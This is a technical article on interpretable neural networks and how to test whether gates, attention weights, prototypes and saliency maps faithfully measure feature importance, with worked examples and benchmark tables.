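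The design belongs to both ad-hoc classes. It also requires few concepts, and each relevance must change little between inputs with similar concepts. For images, the network learns its concepts with an autoencoder, and users see each concept as the training images that activate it most. The product θᵢhᵢ is a concept's exact contribution, but a deep network computes the concept from the pixels, so the importance of individual pixels remains unknown. Users can read the importance of inputs directly only when the concepts are the inputs.

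Stable relevances do not guarantee a stable explanation. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, altered images of handwritten digits to change the concepts without changing the prediction. In one case, the network still classified a 9 correctly while its concepts resembled those of a 2. The relevances hardly changed. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered image were often closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of unaltered images of the same digit were to each other. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is large if pixel values range from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The attack still shows that constraining the relevances θ does not protect the concepts h.

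### Labels for the middle layers

Learned concepts have no names, so people have to guess what they mean. Deep supervision instead trains middle layers on a labelled task. In the version Fan and colleagues describe, each label is a necessary condition for the next. For example, a middle layer could learn to predict whether a bearing has any fault, and the last layer whether its inner ring is faulty.

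Fan and colleagues call this model renovation. But if the middle layer's answer only contributes to the training loss, the formula for the final prediction stays the same, and the method is an interpretable representation. A network for lung scans that they also mention fits the renovation category better, because it predicts characteristics such as a nodule's roundness and passes them to the module that estimates malignancy. This module also receives unlabelled features, so the named characteristics may account for little of its output.

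Concept bottleneck models have no unlabelled path from input to prediction. As Ji and colleagues explain, one network scores the input on named concepts, and a second, usually linear, makes the prediction from those scores alone. Suppose a model gives a pump scores of 0.9 for "misaligned shaft" and 0.2 for "worn seal", and predicts wear as twice the first score plus the second. The prediction is 2.0, of which the shaft contributes 1.8 and the seal 0.2. If an engineer inspects the seal and corrects its score to 1, the prediction rises to 2.8.

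These contributions give the importance of each concept, but the engineer would need a post-hoc method to find which sensors determined the scores. Labelling concepts is also expensive, and the labels may leave out useful information. Some later designs add a side channel for this information. This may improve predictions, but the named concepts then no longer explain all of the output.

### Rules for easy cases and shortcuts for simple features

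Fan and colleagues' hybrid of readable rules and a black box explains only the cases that the rules decide. For the original pump, the rule "if all three readings are low, there is no wear" covers one of the four cases. It fully explains that prediction but none of the other three, so users need to know what share of cases the rules cover. The black box need not change, but the combined system may make different predictions from the black box alone. The deployed system is a renovation even if the network inside it is unchanged, as it is when a user keeps gates in front of a frozen network.

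*Not All Features Are Equal* (Lu and Yang, 2019) uses gates to route features rather than weight them. At every layer, a gate of 0 sends a feature straight to the final linear layer, and a gate of 1 sends it through the next hidden layer. A penalty on the number of gates set to 1 encourages direct routes, so the method belongs to both ad-hoc classes.

In one example, the label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and x₃ exceeds 0.5. The network sends x₃ directly to the final layer but processes x₁ and x₂ first, because their effect depends on the combination. Each input's gate shows how much processing it needs, so the gate for x₃ is 0. A user who mistook the gates for importance scores would conclude that x₃ does not matter. The final layer's weight on x₃ is a better guide to its importance, but x₁ and x₂ have no comparable weight.

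### Changed networks in post-hoc classes

Fan and colleagues also put several modified architectures into post-hoc classes. It is best to classify the modified network and the explanation drawn from it separately. The network is a renovation if its designer modified it to make it more interpretable. The explanation is built in if the network computes it as a step in making its prediction, and post-hoc if someone derives it afterwards.

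**Prototype networks.** Fan and colleagues file these under explaining by case. ProtoPNet, which Di Marino and colleagues describe in detail, compares every patch of an encoded image with stored prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird. A common formula for the similarity, given by Ji and colleagues, is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where d is the distance and ε is a tiny constant. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a linear layer turns these into class scores. Squared distances of 0.25 and 1 give similarities of about 1.61 and 0.69. If the first prototype belongs to the class and has a weight of 1, and the second belongs to another class and has a weight of −0.5, the score is about 1.26.

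"Explaining by case" correctly describes what the user sees, but the post-hoc label is wrong because the prediction depends on the similarities. ProtoPNet belongs to both ad-hoc classes because it adds a layer and its loss includes terms that pull patches towards prototypes of their own class and push them away from those of other classes. It can show which region of an image matched, but a similarity score does not show whether the match was in colour, shape or texture. One extension adds text to explain this.

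To understand a prediction, a user also needs to look at more than the closest prototype. Zheng and colleagues altered a handwritten 2 so that its nearest prototype in an earlier prototype network was a 0. The network still classified it as a 2 because its prediction combined the distances to all 15 prototypes.

A class activation map is correctly classified as a saliency method, since the user calculates it after training. The pooling layer it requires is a renovation if the designer included it for this purpose. This layer also makes the map exact in one respect, because the class score is the average of the map's values plus any constant. With no constant, a map with four positions valued 5, 1, 0 and 2 gives a score of 2, and the first position contributes 1.25 of it.

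The exactness applies only to positions in the last convolutional layer, each of which may depend on a large part of the image. The maps can still reveal serious errors. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which the maps showed that a pneumonia-detection network could rely on metal tokens in chest X-rays. A later method, Grad-CAM, replaces the weights that link each feature map to a class with gradients, so it can be applied post hoc, without renovating the network.

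**Attention.** Fan and colleagues discuss attention under "explaining by text" because captioning networks use it to link words to parts of an image. In their medical examples, however, they place networks with attention under "saliency", "explaining by text" and "model renovation". The text category suits a caption, but attention weights are part of the network's calculation. A network with attention is a renovation if its designer added the attention for interpretability, but designers often add it for other reasons.

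Attention weights may not measure importance. According to Fan and colleagues, Jain and Wallace argued that attention maps are not explanations, because the weights did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance and changing them did not change the predictions. Both can happen because an attention module outputs a weighted average of features. If two regions have features of 4 and 0 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the output is 0.8, and all of it comes from the region with the smaller weight. If both features are 3, the output is 3 whatever the weights are.

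These observations show that an attention weight is not the same as an input's contribution to the output, and that other weights might have worked equally well. The network did still use its attention weights to compute the output. Ji and colleagues list several attempts to repair attention. One separates out an "effective attention" that reflects importance better, another makes the weights more stable when the input changes slightly, and a third uses a penalty to make the hidden features more diverse, which should make cases like the second example rarer. Other researchers train attention to match the words that people marked as reasons, which may make the explanation more convincing without making it more faithful.

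Agreement with experts has the same limitation. In a network for detecting bleeding in the brain, 78.1% of the bleeding points lay within the attention maps, but this overlap does not show how much the diagnosis depended on those regions.

**Radial basis function networks.** Each neuron in these networks responds according to the input's distance from a stored centre:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

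Suppose a neuron is centred at high vibration and high temperature, (1, 1), with w = 3 and σ = 1. It outputs 3 at the centre, 1.82 if one reading is low and 1.10 if both are. This resembles the rule "if vibration and temperature are both high, wear is 3", except that the rule can apply partially.

These networks are renovations by Fan and colleagues' own criteria, because they have a purpose-built activation function. Fan and colleagues instead classify them as proxies because they correspond to systems of fuzzy rules, which can be partly true. But a proxy imitates another model, and here the network itself has the readable form. The extracted rules are a post-hoc translation of the network. Neither the network nor the rules rank the inputs, because the distance treats all inputs alike.

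The same architecture can serve both purposes. Vaughan and colleagues suggest training their additive network on the predictions of another model, which would make it a proxy for that model. Fan and colleagues list an additive model trained this way under proxy.

| Method | Class given by Fan and colleagues | Changed network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | Model renovation | None | Post-hoc |
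| Prototype network | Explaining by case | Both ad-hoc classes | Built in |
| Class activation map | Saliency | Model renovation, if the pooling layer is there for the map | Post-hoc |
| Attention | Explaining by text | Model renovation, if added for interpretability | Built in, but the weights are not contributions |
| Radial basis function network | Proxy | Model renovation | Post-hoc translation into rules |
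| Additive model trained to imitate another model | Proxy | None in the original model | Post-hoc |

### Five kinds of self-interpretable network

Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five classes by the form of their explanations: attribution, function, concept, prototype and rule. The attribution class contains additive and self-explaining networks as well as attention and LassoNet.

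| Class | What the user reads | Importance of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A coefficient or contribution for each feature | Readable if the features are the inputs |
| Function | Curves or an equation | Depends on how the user defines importance |
| Concept | Scores and weights for concepts | Needs a further method |
| Prototype | Similar examples from the training data | At most, the regions that matched |
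| Rule | Logical conditions | Which inputs appear in a rule, but not always how much each matters |

The function class includes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, which have a learned curve on every connection. A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive network, so each input has an exact contribution. This is no longer true with more layers. Suppose the first layer adds two inputs and the second squares the sum. For inputs of 1 and 1, the output is 4. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 3, and these two effects add up to 6, more than the whole output. There is therefore no unique way to divide the output between the inputs, even though every curve is readable.

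Other networks in this class learn equations. GINN-LP, for example, can recover physical laws such as the formula for kinetic energy, ½mv². The formula shows that doubling the speed increases the energy more than doubling the mass does, but a ranking of the inputs by importance for a dataset would also depend on how much each one varies.

Networks in the rule class replace logical operations with smooth versions that an optimiser can train. If two conditions are true to degrees of 0.8 and 0.5, "and" can mean their product, 0.4, or the smaller value, 0.5. A slight change in either condition affects the product, but only a change in the second affects the smaller value. Two networks with the same readable rule can therefore give their inputs different importance.

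All five classes concern the architecture, so most methods in them are model renovations. These methods often include a penalty that makes them interpretable representations as well. The recent methods NIMO (2025) and *GRAFT* (2026) both belong to the attribution class. *GRAFT* is included because it uses stochastic gates, which Ji and colleagues count as a way of sampling features.

### Language models built to be interpretable

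Ji and colleagues' 2025 survey includes two concept bottleneck models for language. CB-LLM builds the bottleneck into a large language model, represents concepts by similarity scores and needs no human labels for them. CB-pLM, a model for proteins, combines labelled concepts with a part for unknown information. Users can change the concept scores in either model and see how the output changes. Both are model renovations and belong to the concept class, but in CB-pLM the labelled concepts may explain only part of the output.

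The weight-sparse transformers of 2025, whose individual weights Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested in 2026, fit none of the five classes. They are easier to analyse than ordinary transformers but do not produce an explanation with each prediction.

Some language models write an explanation in words, either before the answer, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, or together with it. This requires no change to the architecture, so it is not model renovation. When the explanation comes first, the model can use it to produce the answer, which would meet Di Marino and colleagues' condition for strong interpretability. But Ji and colleagues note that the faithfulness of such explanations remains a problem, and the model may also reach its answer directly from the question. Researchers could check this by changing the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes.

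## Checking that a learned weight measures importance

A gate is a trainable number that the optimiser adjusts to lower the loss. This process doesn't require gate values to rank the inputs correctly by importance, so gates, skip weights and attention scores should be tested before they are read as feature importance. The table lists six checks, starting with one that requires no further training.

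| Check | Sign of failure | Use for post-hoc scores |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for rescaling | Gates and gradients rank the inputs differently | Rarely needed |
| Plant useless inputs | They rank above useful ones | Yes |
| Duplicate inputs and repeat the training | Inputs change places from run to run | Yes |
| Remove the top-ranked inputs | Predictions suffer no more than after removing random inputs | Yes |
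| Predict from the selected values alone | Accuracy collapses | Yes, if the method selects inputs for each example |
| Randomise the weights or the labels | The ranking stays the same | Yes |

### Rescaling the gates

Suppose a network has gates of 0.8 and 0.2 on two inputs, and the next layer multiplies the results by 1 and 4. Both inputs then reach the rest of the network multiplied by 0.8. Gates of 0.5 and 0.5 followed by weights of 1.6 and 1.6 have the same effect. Yet the first pair makes one input look four times as important as the other, while the second makes them look equal. Both pairs of gates add up to 1, so a penalty on the sum is the same for both.

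In general, let gⱼ be the gate on input j and Wₖⱼ the weight from that gate to neuron k. For any non-zero numbers cⱼ,

Σⱼ (Wₖⱼ/cⱼ)(cⱼgⱼ)xⱼ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼgⱼxⱼ.

The function that the network computes depends only on the products Wₖⱼgⱼ, so multiplying each gate by its own non-zero number and dividing the weights behind it by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. If no gate is zero, this rescaling can give the gates any other non-zero values, ranked in any order. Only a gate of exactly zero always has a clear meaning, because no rescaling can change it.

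Rescaling also gives a more general reason why penalising the distance of the gates' sum from 1, as the 2021 layer does, doesn't favour sparse solutions. If a network's non-negative gates add up to a positive number S, dividing them by S and multiplying the next layer's weights by S brings the penalty to zero without changing any prediction. This works whether the network uses two inputs or all of them. An L1 penalty can be reduced in a similar way, since dividing every gate by ten cuts it to a tenth, and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten keeps the predictions the same. Rewarding uneven gates would not help either. Gates of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 look sparse, but the three inputs count equally if the next layer's weights on the last two are 98 times as large as those on the first.

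An L2 penalty on the next layer's weights removes much of this freedom. Let gⱼ be the gate on input j, Wⱼ the next layer's weights on that input, and aⱼ = gⱼ‖Wⱼ‖ the size of their products. For given products, the penalty is proportional to Σaⱼ²/gⱼ². If the gates must add up to 1, the penalty is smallest when each gate is proportional to aⱼ^(2/3). Two inputs with product sizes of 0.8 and 0.1 then get gates of 0.8 and 0.2, which rank the inputs correctly but understate the difference between them, giving a factor of 4 instead of 8.

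Freezing the next layer also helps, because a change in a gate then changes what the neurons receive. But the gates are still not directly comparable, since gates of 0.8 and 0.2 pass on equal amounts when the frozen weights are 1 and 4. Later layers can also compensate for a change in a gate. In the pump network, even if the first layer is frozen, halving the thermometer's gate and doubling the weight on the temperature neuron's output leaves the network's output unchanged. Suwa and colleagues prevent this compensation by freezing the whole network. Tying the next layer's weights to the gate, as LassoNet's bound ties hidden weights to skip weights, limits how far those weights can compensate for a small gate, but later layers can still do so.

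Trained gates may still rank inputs well despite this, because training may give informative inputs larger gates. If an optimiser follows the gradient in very small steps and there is no penalty, gⱼ² − ‖Wⱼ‖² stays constant for each input. Suppose every gate and every ‖Wⱼ‖ starts at 1. An input whose product gⱼ‖Wⱼ‖ grows to 4 gets a gate of 2, while one whose product stays at 1 keeps a gate of 1, so the order is correct. Larger steps, adaptive optimisers and penalties disturb this balance by an amount that only an experiment can measure.

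A quick check is to compare the gates with the average size of the gradient with respect to each input. The gradient depends only on the function, so rescaling does not affect it. The inputs also need a common scale, because recording a temperature in thousandths of a degree would allow its gate to be 1,000 times smaller.

### Planting useless inputs

A researcher can add inputs that are known to be useless and see where they rank. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, a 2023 benchmark, tested 20 methods this way. In the dataset called XOR, the class depends on whether two inputs lie on the same side of 0.5. In RING, it depends on whether the point defined by two inputs falls on a ring. Two more datasets combine these rules, with four informative inputs in one and six in the other. Each dataset has 1,000 samples and up to 2,048 inputs, all of them noise except the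 informative ones.

The table shows the percentage of informative inputs that reached the top places, averaged over all dataset sizes. If there are four informative inputs, only the top four places count. The averages include cases without noise inputs, so even a random ranking scores 18% to 25%.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING and XOR | RING, XOR and a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
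| mRMR, a filter that avoids repetition | 100.0 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| CancelOut, sigmoid version | 21.2 | 67.4 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| CancelOut, softmax version | 14.4 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 |
| Gradients | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 | 56.1 |
| Random ranking | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

The Concrete Autoencoder and the softmax version of CancelOut did little better than chance. Softmax gates always add up to 1, so their failure fits the argument about rescaling. It doesn't prove the argument, because the sigmoid version also had a penalty.

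Random forests and mRMR did well on RING because each of its inputs is informative on its own. In XOR, neither input is informative alone, so a tree gains nothing from its first split on either. LassoNet scored highest on XOR.

Some of these failures have little to do with the importance scores. On RING, the neural networks predicted hardly better than chance with more than 32 inputs. If a network has not learned to use the informative inputs, a faithful score should not rank them highly. A test with planted inputs should therefore report the network's accuracy too. The evidence against a score is much stronger when other methods find the informative inputs in the same network, as happened with Suwa and colleagues' gates on SynthA.

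The benchmark's fifth dataset has seven inputs that cause the target and 74 that merely correlate with it. The best method, Shapley values computed for a random forest, placed an average of two of the seven causes in its top seven inputs, and LassoNet placed one. A high importance score is therefore poor evidence that an input is a cause.

In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) made the planted inputs harder to reject. They took 12 real datasets and added random noise, noisy copies of real inputs, or products of pairs of inputs. They then trained a new network on each method's top-ranked inputs, keeping as many as the original dataset had. The products may be useful, so choosing one is not necessarily a mistake, and only the new network's performance can show whether it was. The table gives each method's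 average rank (lower is better) when three quarters of the inputs were additions and the new network was an ordinary feedforward network.

| Method | Noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| F-test on each input | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| Group penalty on the first layer | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive group penalty | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
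| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

The F-test, a filter that measures each input's linear relationship with the target, was among the best at rejecting noise, but with products it did worse than no selection at all. Rejecting random noise is therefore only the easiest version of this check.

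Deep Lasso is Cherepanova and colleagues' own method. It adds a penalty of

λ·Σⱼ ‖∂L/∂xⱼ‖₂

to the training loss, where the norm combines the gradients of the prediction loss L with respect to input j over all the training examples. The same norm then serves as the input's importance. Because it uses gradients, rescaling the weights cannot alter the score. Its good results still show only that its top inputs are useful to another network, which is weaker than showing how much the first network relied on them.

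Later tests give fairly weak support for neural methods. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a new method with LassoNet, Deep Feature Selection and the lasso on simulated data. The new method did particularly well with few samples, but its own designers ran the comparison. They report the shares of relevant and irrelevant inputs that each method selected. A low value for the second can be misleading. If five of 200 inputs matter and a method selects those five plus ten others, it has selected only about 5% of the irrelevant inputs, but two thirds of its selections are wrong.

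*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods, including the lasso and random forests but no neural gates, on 71 real datasets. It added noise inputs and recorded what share of the selected inputs came from the original data. The F-test and filters based on information theory did best, and *SelectArena* recommends the F-test when interpretability is the main aim. But it added only independent noise, which the F-test also rejected well in the 2023 benchmark. The F-test would still miss both inputs in the coin-flip example.

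One method in *SelectArena* did worse than random selection, possibly because it discards redundant inputs. Suppose a noise input is added to the pump's three inputs, and the user must keep three of the four. Keeping one vibration sensor, the thermometer and the noise allows perfect predictions, but only two of those three inputs are original, so the check penalises the method for dropping a redundant sensor.

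### Duplicating inputs and repeating the training

To see how a method treats correlated inputs, an engineer can add an exact copy of an important input and retrain several times. The score may split between the two inputs or move from one to the other between runs. In both cases, the score of a single input is unreliable, although the total for the pair may be stable. The engineer should vary the random starting weights and the training data separately, since either can change the ranking.

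The ranking can be unstable even when accuracy is good. In Varma's work on handwritten digits, adding an L1 penalty to the gates hardly changed accuracy but replaced 18% of the pixels ranked in the top tenth.

Schäfer and colleagues measured stability by repeating each selection on 25 resampled versions of the data. Their index corrects for overlap that would occur by chance. If two selections of k inputs out of d have r in common, their agreement is

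(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d),

and the index averages this over all pairs. They treat values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent. Suppose a method always selects the pump's thermometer and one vibration sensor, choosing each sensor half the time. About half the pairs of selections are identical and have an agreement of 1. The others share only the thermometer and have an agreement of −0.5. The index is about 0.25, which counts as poor, although every selection predicts wear perfectly. Treating the two sensors as one group would raise the index to 1.

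Most methods in *SelectArena* were stable with many samples per input and less stable with fewer. The F-test was among the most stable, while random forests and single decision trees were less stable, though they predicted better. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since ranking the inputs alphabetically would give the same result every time.

The measure should match how people will use the scores. Suwa and colleagues ran a test with 50 inputs, of which two were informative. Every method found both, but the correlation between full rankings was close to zero because the other 48 inputs came in a random order.

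An importance test can work even when inputs are strongly correlated. *AICO* (2025) presents a post-hoc significance test that replaces an input with a reference value, such as its average. On a simulated task with a known answer, a correlation of 0.85 between two of a neural network's inputs did not impair the results. However, inputs with a correlation of 0.85 each still carry some information of their own. If two inputs are identical, no test can determine from the data which one drives the target.

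### Removing inputs with and without retraining

The simplest removal test masks the top-ranked inputs and measures how much worse the same network predicts. Like shuffling, masking can produce examples unlike any in the training data, and the network may predict worse partly because of that difference. Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR, avoids this by training a new network on the masked data, but the new network may learn to use inputs that the original did not.

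Both problems can occur in the pump network. Its vibration neuron predicts perfectly with weights of 2 and 0 on the two sensors, and also with weights of 11 and −9, because the sensors always give the same reading. The table shows the average squared error after setting sensor readings to zero.

| Weights on the sensors | Sensor removed | Error without retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
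| 2 and 0 | First | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and −9 | First | 2 | 0 |
| 11 and −9 | Second | 40.5 | 0 |
| Either | Both | 2 | 1 |

With weights of 2 and 0, the test without retraining correctly shows that the network uses only the first sensor, but the test with retraining doesn't show this difference. With weights of 11 and −9, removing the second sensor causes about 20 times as much error as removing both, because removing only one makes the two sensors' readings differ, which never happens in practice.

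Masking without retraining is better for finding out what a particular network uses, provided that the masked inputs remain realistic, while retraining better shows which sensors an engineer can do without. In both tests, removing strongly correlated inputs together is safer. Some evaluations move even further from the original network than retraining does. Atashgahi and colleagues, for instance, trained a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, on the inputs that their neural networks had chosen.

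A removal test also needs a random ranking for comparison. Varma retrained networks on a tenth of the 617 inputs in a set of speech recordings, with these accuracies:

| Ranking | Top tenth | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, with the smallest removed in stages | 90.0% | 41.1% |
| Average gradient | 84.1% | 49.8% |
| Permutation importance | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| Random choice, average of ten | 76.6% | – |

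The top tenth of inputs by permutation importance gave an accuracy of 78.7%, only slightly better than random inputs. The gates' top tenth did much better than random and their bottom tenth much worse, so the gates clearly passed the check.

### Selections that carry the answer

Methods that select different inputs for each example need another check, because the predictor can infer the answer from which inputs were selected. Suppose a pump's vibration and temperature readings are independent, each is 0 or 1, and wear is their sum. A selector receives both readings and determines which to pass to the predictor. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives the following scheme.

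| Vibration | Temperature | Shown to the predictor | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Vibration is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Temperature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Temperature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor can learn the right answer for each row, even though it never sees both of the readings that determine the sum. A user would wrongly conclude that high vibration alone explains a wear of 2. If you don't know the selector's scheme, a vibration reading of 1 leaves wear of 1 and 2 equally likely.

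Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks information in this way unless the probability of each selection depends only on the values it reveals. Vibration is 1 in the first and third rows, but the selector reveals it only in the first, so the choice must depend on the hidden temperature. One such pair of examples is enough to prove a leak.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the selector and predictor together encourages this behaviour. If the inputs fully determine the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of inputs revealed is to reveal at most one per example. The selector classifies the example itself and passes the class to the predictor through its choice of input.

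To detect this, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs masked at random, independently of the selector. EVAL-X therefore cannot learn the selector's code and has to predict from the revealed values. They also built REAL-X, a selection method whose predictor is also trained on random masks. The table gives accuracies on handwritten digits.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
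|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so nearly all its success came from the choice of pixel.

A selector may also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level may make a heart scan the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could select only the relevant image and leave out the troponin result that determined the choice. In simulations with such an input, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, while REAL-X always did.

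EVAL-X does not detect every leak. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a if c is heads and b if c is tails 90% of the time. A selector that reveals only the relevant one of a and b leaks the value of c through its choice. The value of a alone predicts the label correctly 70% of the time, but someone who knows that the selector chose a because c was heads can predict it correctly 90% of the time.

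EVAL-X gives this selector a better score than one that always reveals c, which does not leak but is useless by itself. ROAR gives the leaking selector a perfect score, because the inputs left after removing its choice contain no information about the label. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which also measures how much the choice reveals about the label once the values are known. They used it to find leaks in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

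Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leaks by choosing the inputs in sequence. Their method, SUWR, bases each choice only on values it has already revealed, and it cannot undo a choice. In the coin example, it could reveal c first and then whichever of a and b is relevant. The user would see everything that influenced the selection.

Unlike a gate that is the same for every example, attention scores and coefficients that vary between examples can leak in this way, because later layers may extract information from the scores themselves. Post-hoc methods carry the same risk if they train a new predictor together with the selector, as L2X does.

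### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests, mainly for post-hoc explanations. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the maps hardly differ, they cannot explain what the original network learned.

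Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained network nor labels. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them because some methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the bird in an input image remained visible even after much of the network had been randomized.

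The weight randomisation test can't distinguish good gates from bad ones. Gates are stored parameters, so randomising all the other layers ruins the predictions but leaves the gates unchanged, whether or not they measured importance. The result does show that gates have no fixed meaning apart from the weights behind them. Shuffling the labels and retraining is a more useful test. If the same inputs still rank highest, the gates probably reflect something other than the inputs' relationship with the target, such as the inputs' scale or the starting weights.

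When a network computes a new explanation for each input, the weight test works much as it does for post-hoc maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, as it should.

The results can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. A good map should highlight that object and change if the network learns to classify the other one. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test. An engineer should therefore test a method on the task it will be used for, rather than rely on results reported for another.

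## Recording a classification when taxonomies disagree

Surveys often give the same method different labels. In a 2022 workshop paper, Søgaard examined ten taxonomies of interpretability methods and found redundant classes, gaps or inconsistencies in every one. Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found similar problems. A short record of what a method does to a network avoids many of these disagreements, though it is longer than a label.

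### How far the taxonomies contradict one another

One redundant taxonomy divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, then again into those that work before, in or after the model. "In" and "after" repeat the intrinsic and post-hoc classes, and "before" methods belong to neither because they only analyse data. Another taxonomy has classes for gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based methods but none for methods based on the sizes of a network's weights. A third is inconsistent because it separates attention-based explanations from rule discovery, although researchers can derive rules from attention weights.

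Fan and colleagues tell their readers that a method can have two labels, and overlapping classes do little harm if users know this. Disagreement between surveys is more serious. Søgaard found six methods that more than one survey had classified, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. Six methods are too few to estimate how often surveys disagree, but these six are well known and a newcomer is likely to look them up.

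LIME is one of the four. Most of the surveys call it local because it fits a linear model around a single prediction, but one calls it both local and global. "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, also shows how to combine explanations of many predictions into a description of the whole model. The surveys probably agree on how LIME works but differ on whether to count this second use.

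Layer-wise relevance propagation, another of the four, divides a network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. Søgaard calls it local. Zhang and colleagues call it semi-local, although their example of a semi-local method explains a group of similar inputs together, and layer-wise relevance propagation handles one input at a time.

Some disagreements are only about wording. The surveys that Speith compared describe LIME as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification and a feature importance method. "Surrogate" and "simplification" refer to the linear model that approximates the network, and "feature importance" refers to what its coefficients show, so all three labels are correct.

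Taxonomies also disagree about integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradients between an input and a baseline, as FairFS does, but for a prediction instead of the loss. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline, then passes the differences back to the inputs. McDermid and colleagues call integrated gradients gradient-based and DeepLIFT perturbation-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the network's structure. Both methods compare the input with a changed one and work backwards through the network, so either kind of label could fit either method.

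### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith traces many of these differences to what each taxonomy sorts by, and identifies four approaches.

| Basis | Example classes | Readers it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | Perturbing the input, using the network's structure, modifying the architecture | Developers of new methods | Does not show what kind of explanation the user gets |
| Result | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | People choosing a method for an application | Does not show how the method gets its result |
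| Conceptual dimensions | Ante-hoc or post-hoc, local or global | People who want a solid overview of the field | Mostly technical, and the list of dimensions can grow very long |
| Mixed | Simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation, local explanation | Newcomers | Diagrams present overlapping classes as if they were separate |

LIME could go into all four example classes in the last row because it simplifies the network, scores features, can display the scores as a picture, and explains one prediction at a time.

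Speith did not review the taxonomy of Fan and colleagues, but it is clearly mixed, since it sorts methods by timing, by what the designer changes and, in classes such as "explaining by case", by what the user sees. This mixing can put a prototype network in a post-hoc class, because its explanations are examples and the only class for examples is post-hoc.

### Søgaard's two axes

Søgaard proposes a taxonomy with only two dimensions. The first separates global methods, which fit parameters to a sample of data, from local ones. The second separates backward methods, which pass gradients or relevance scores back through the network, from forward ones. Attention weights are therefore local and forward, gradients are local and backward, and probes are global and forward. Sparse training is global, and backward because it relies on the network's gradients.

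The aim of classifying methods is to prove things about whole classes at once. For example, users can always average a local method's results over a sample to describe the model as a whole. No method in one class can be mathematically equivalent to a method in another, so researchers looking for equivalences have fewer pairs to check.

A third result, Søgaard's claim that only global methods can be unfaithful, is less convincing. He argues that local methods only read off quantities the network computes, but he classifies LIME as local even though it fits the coefficients of a linear model. Suppose a network outputs 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. If LIME sets each flip to zero in turn and gives all four resulting cases equal weight, its linear model predicts 0.5 in every case and is always off by 0.5. He apparently calls LIME local because it needs only one input and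 no representative sample, but by that definition a local method can be unfaithful.

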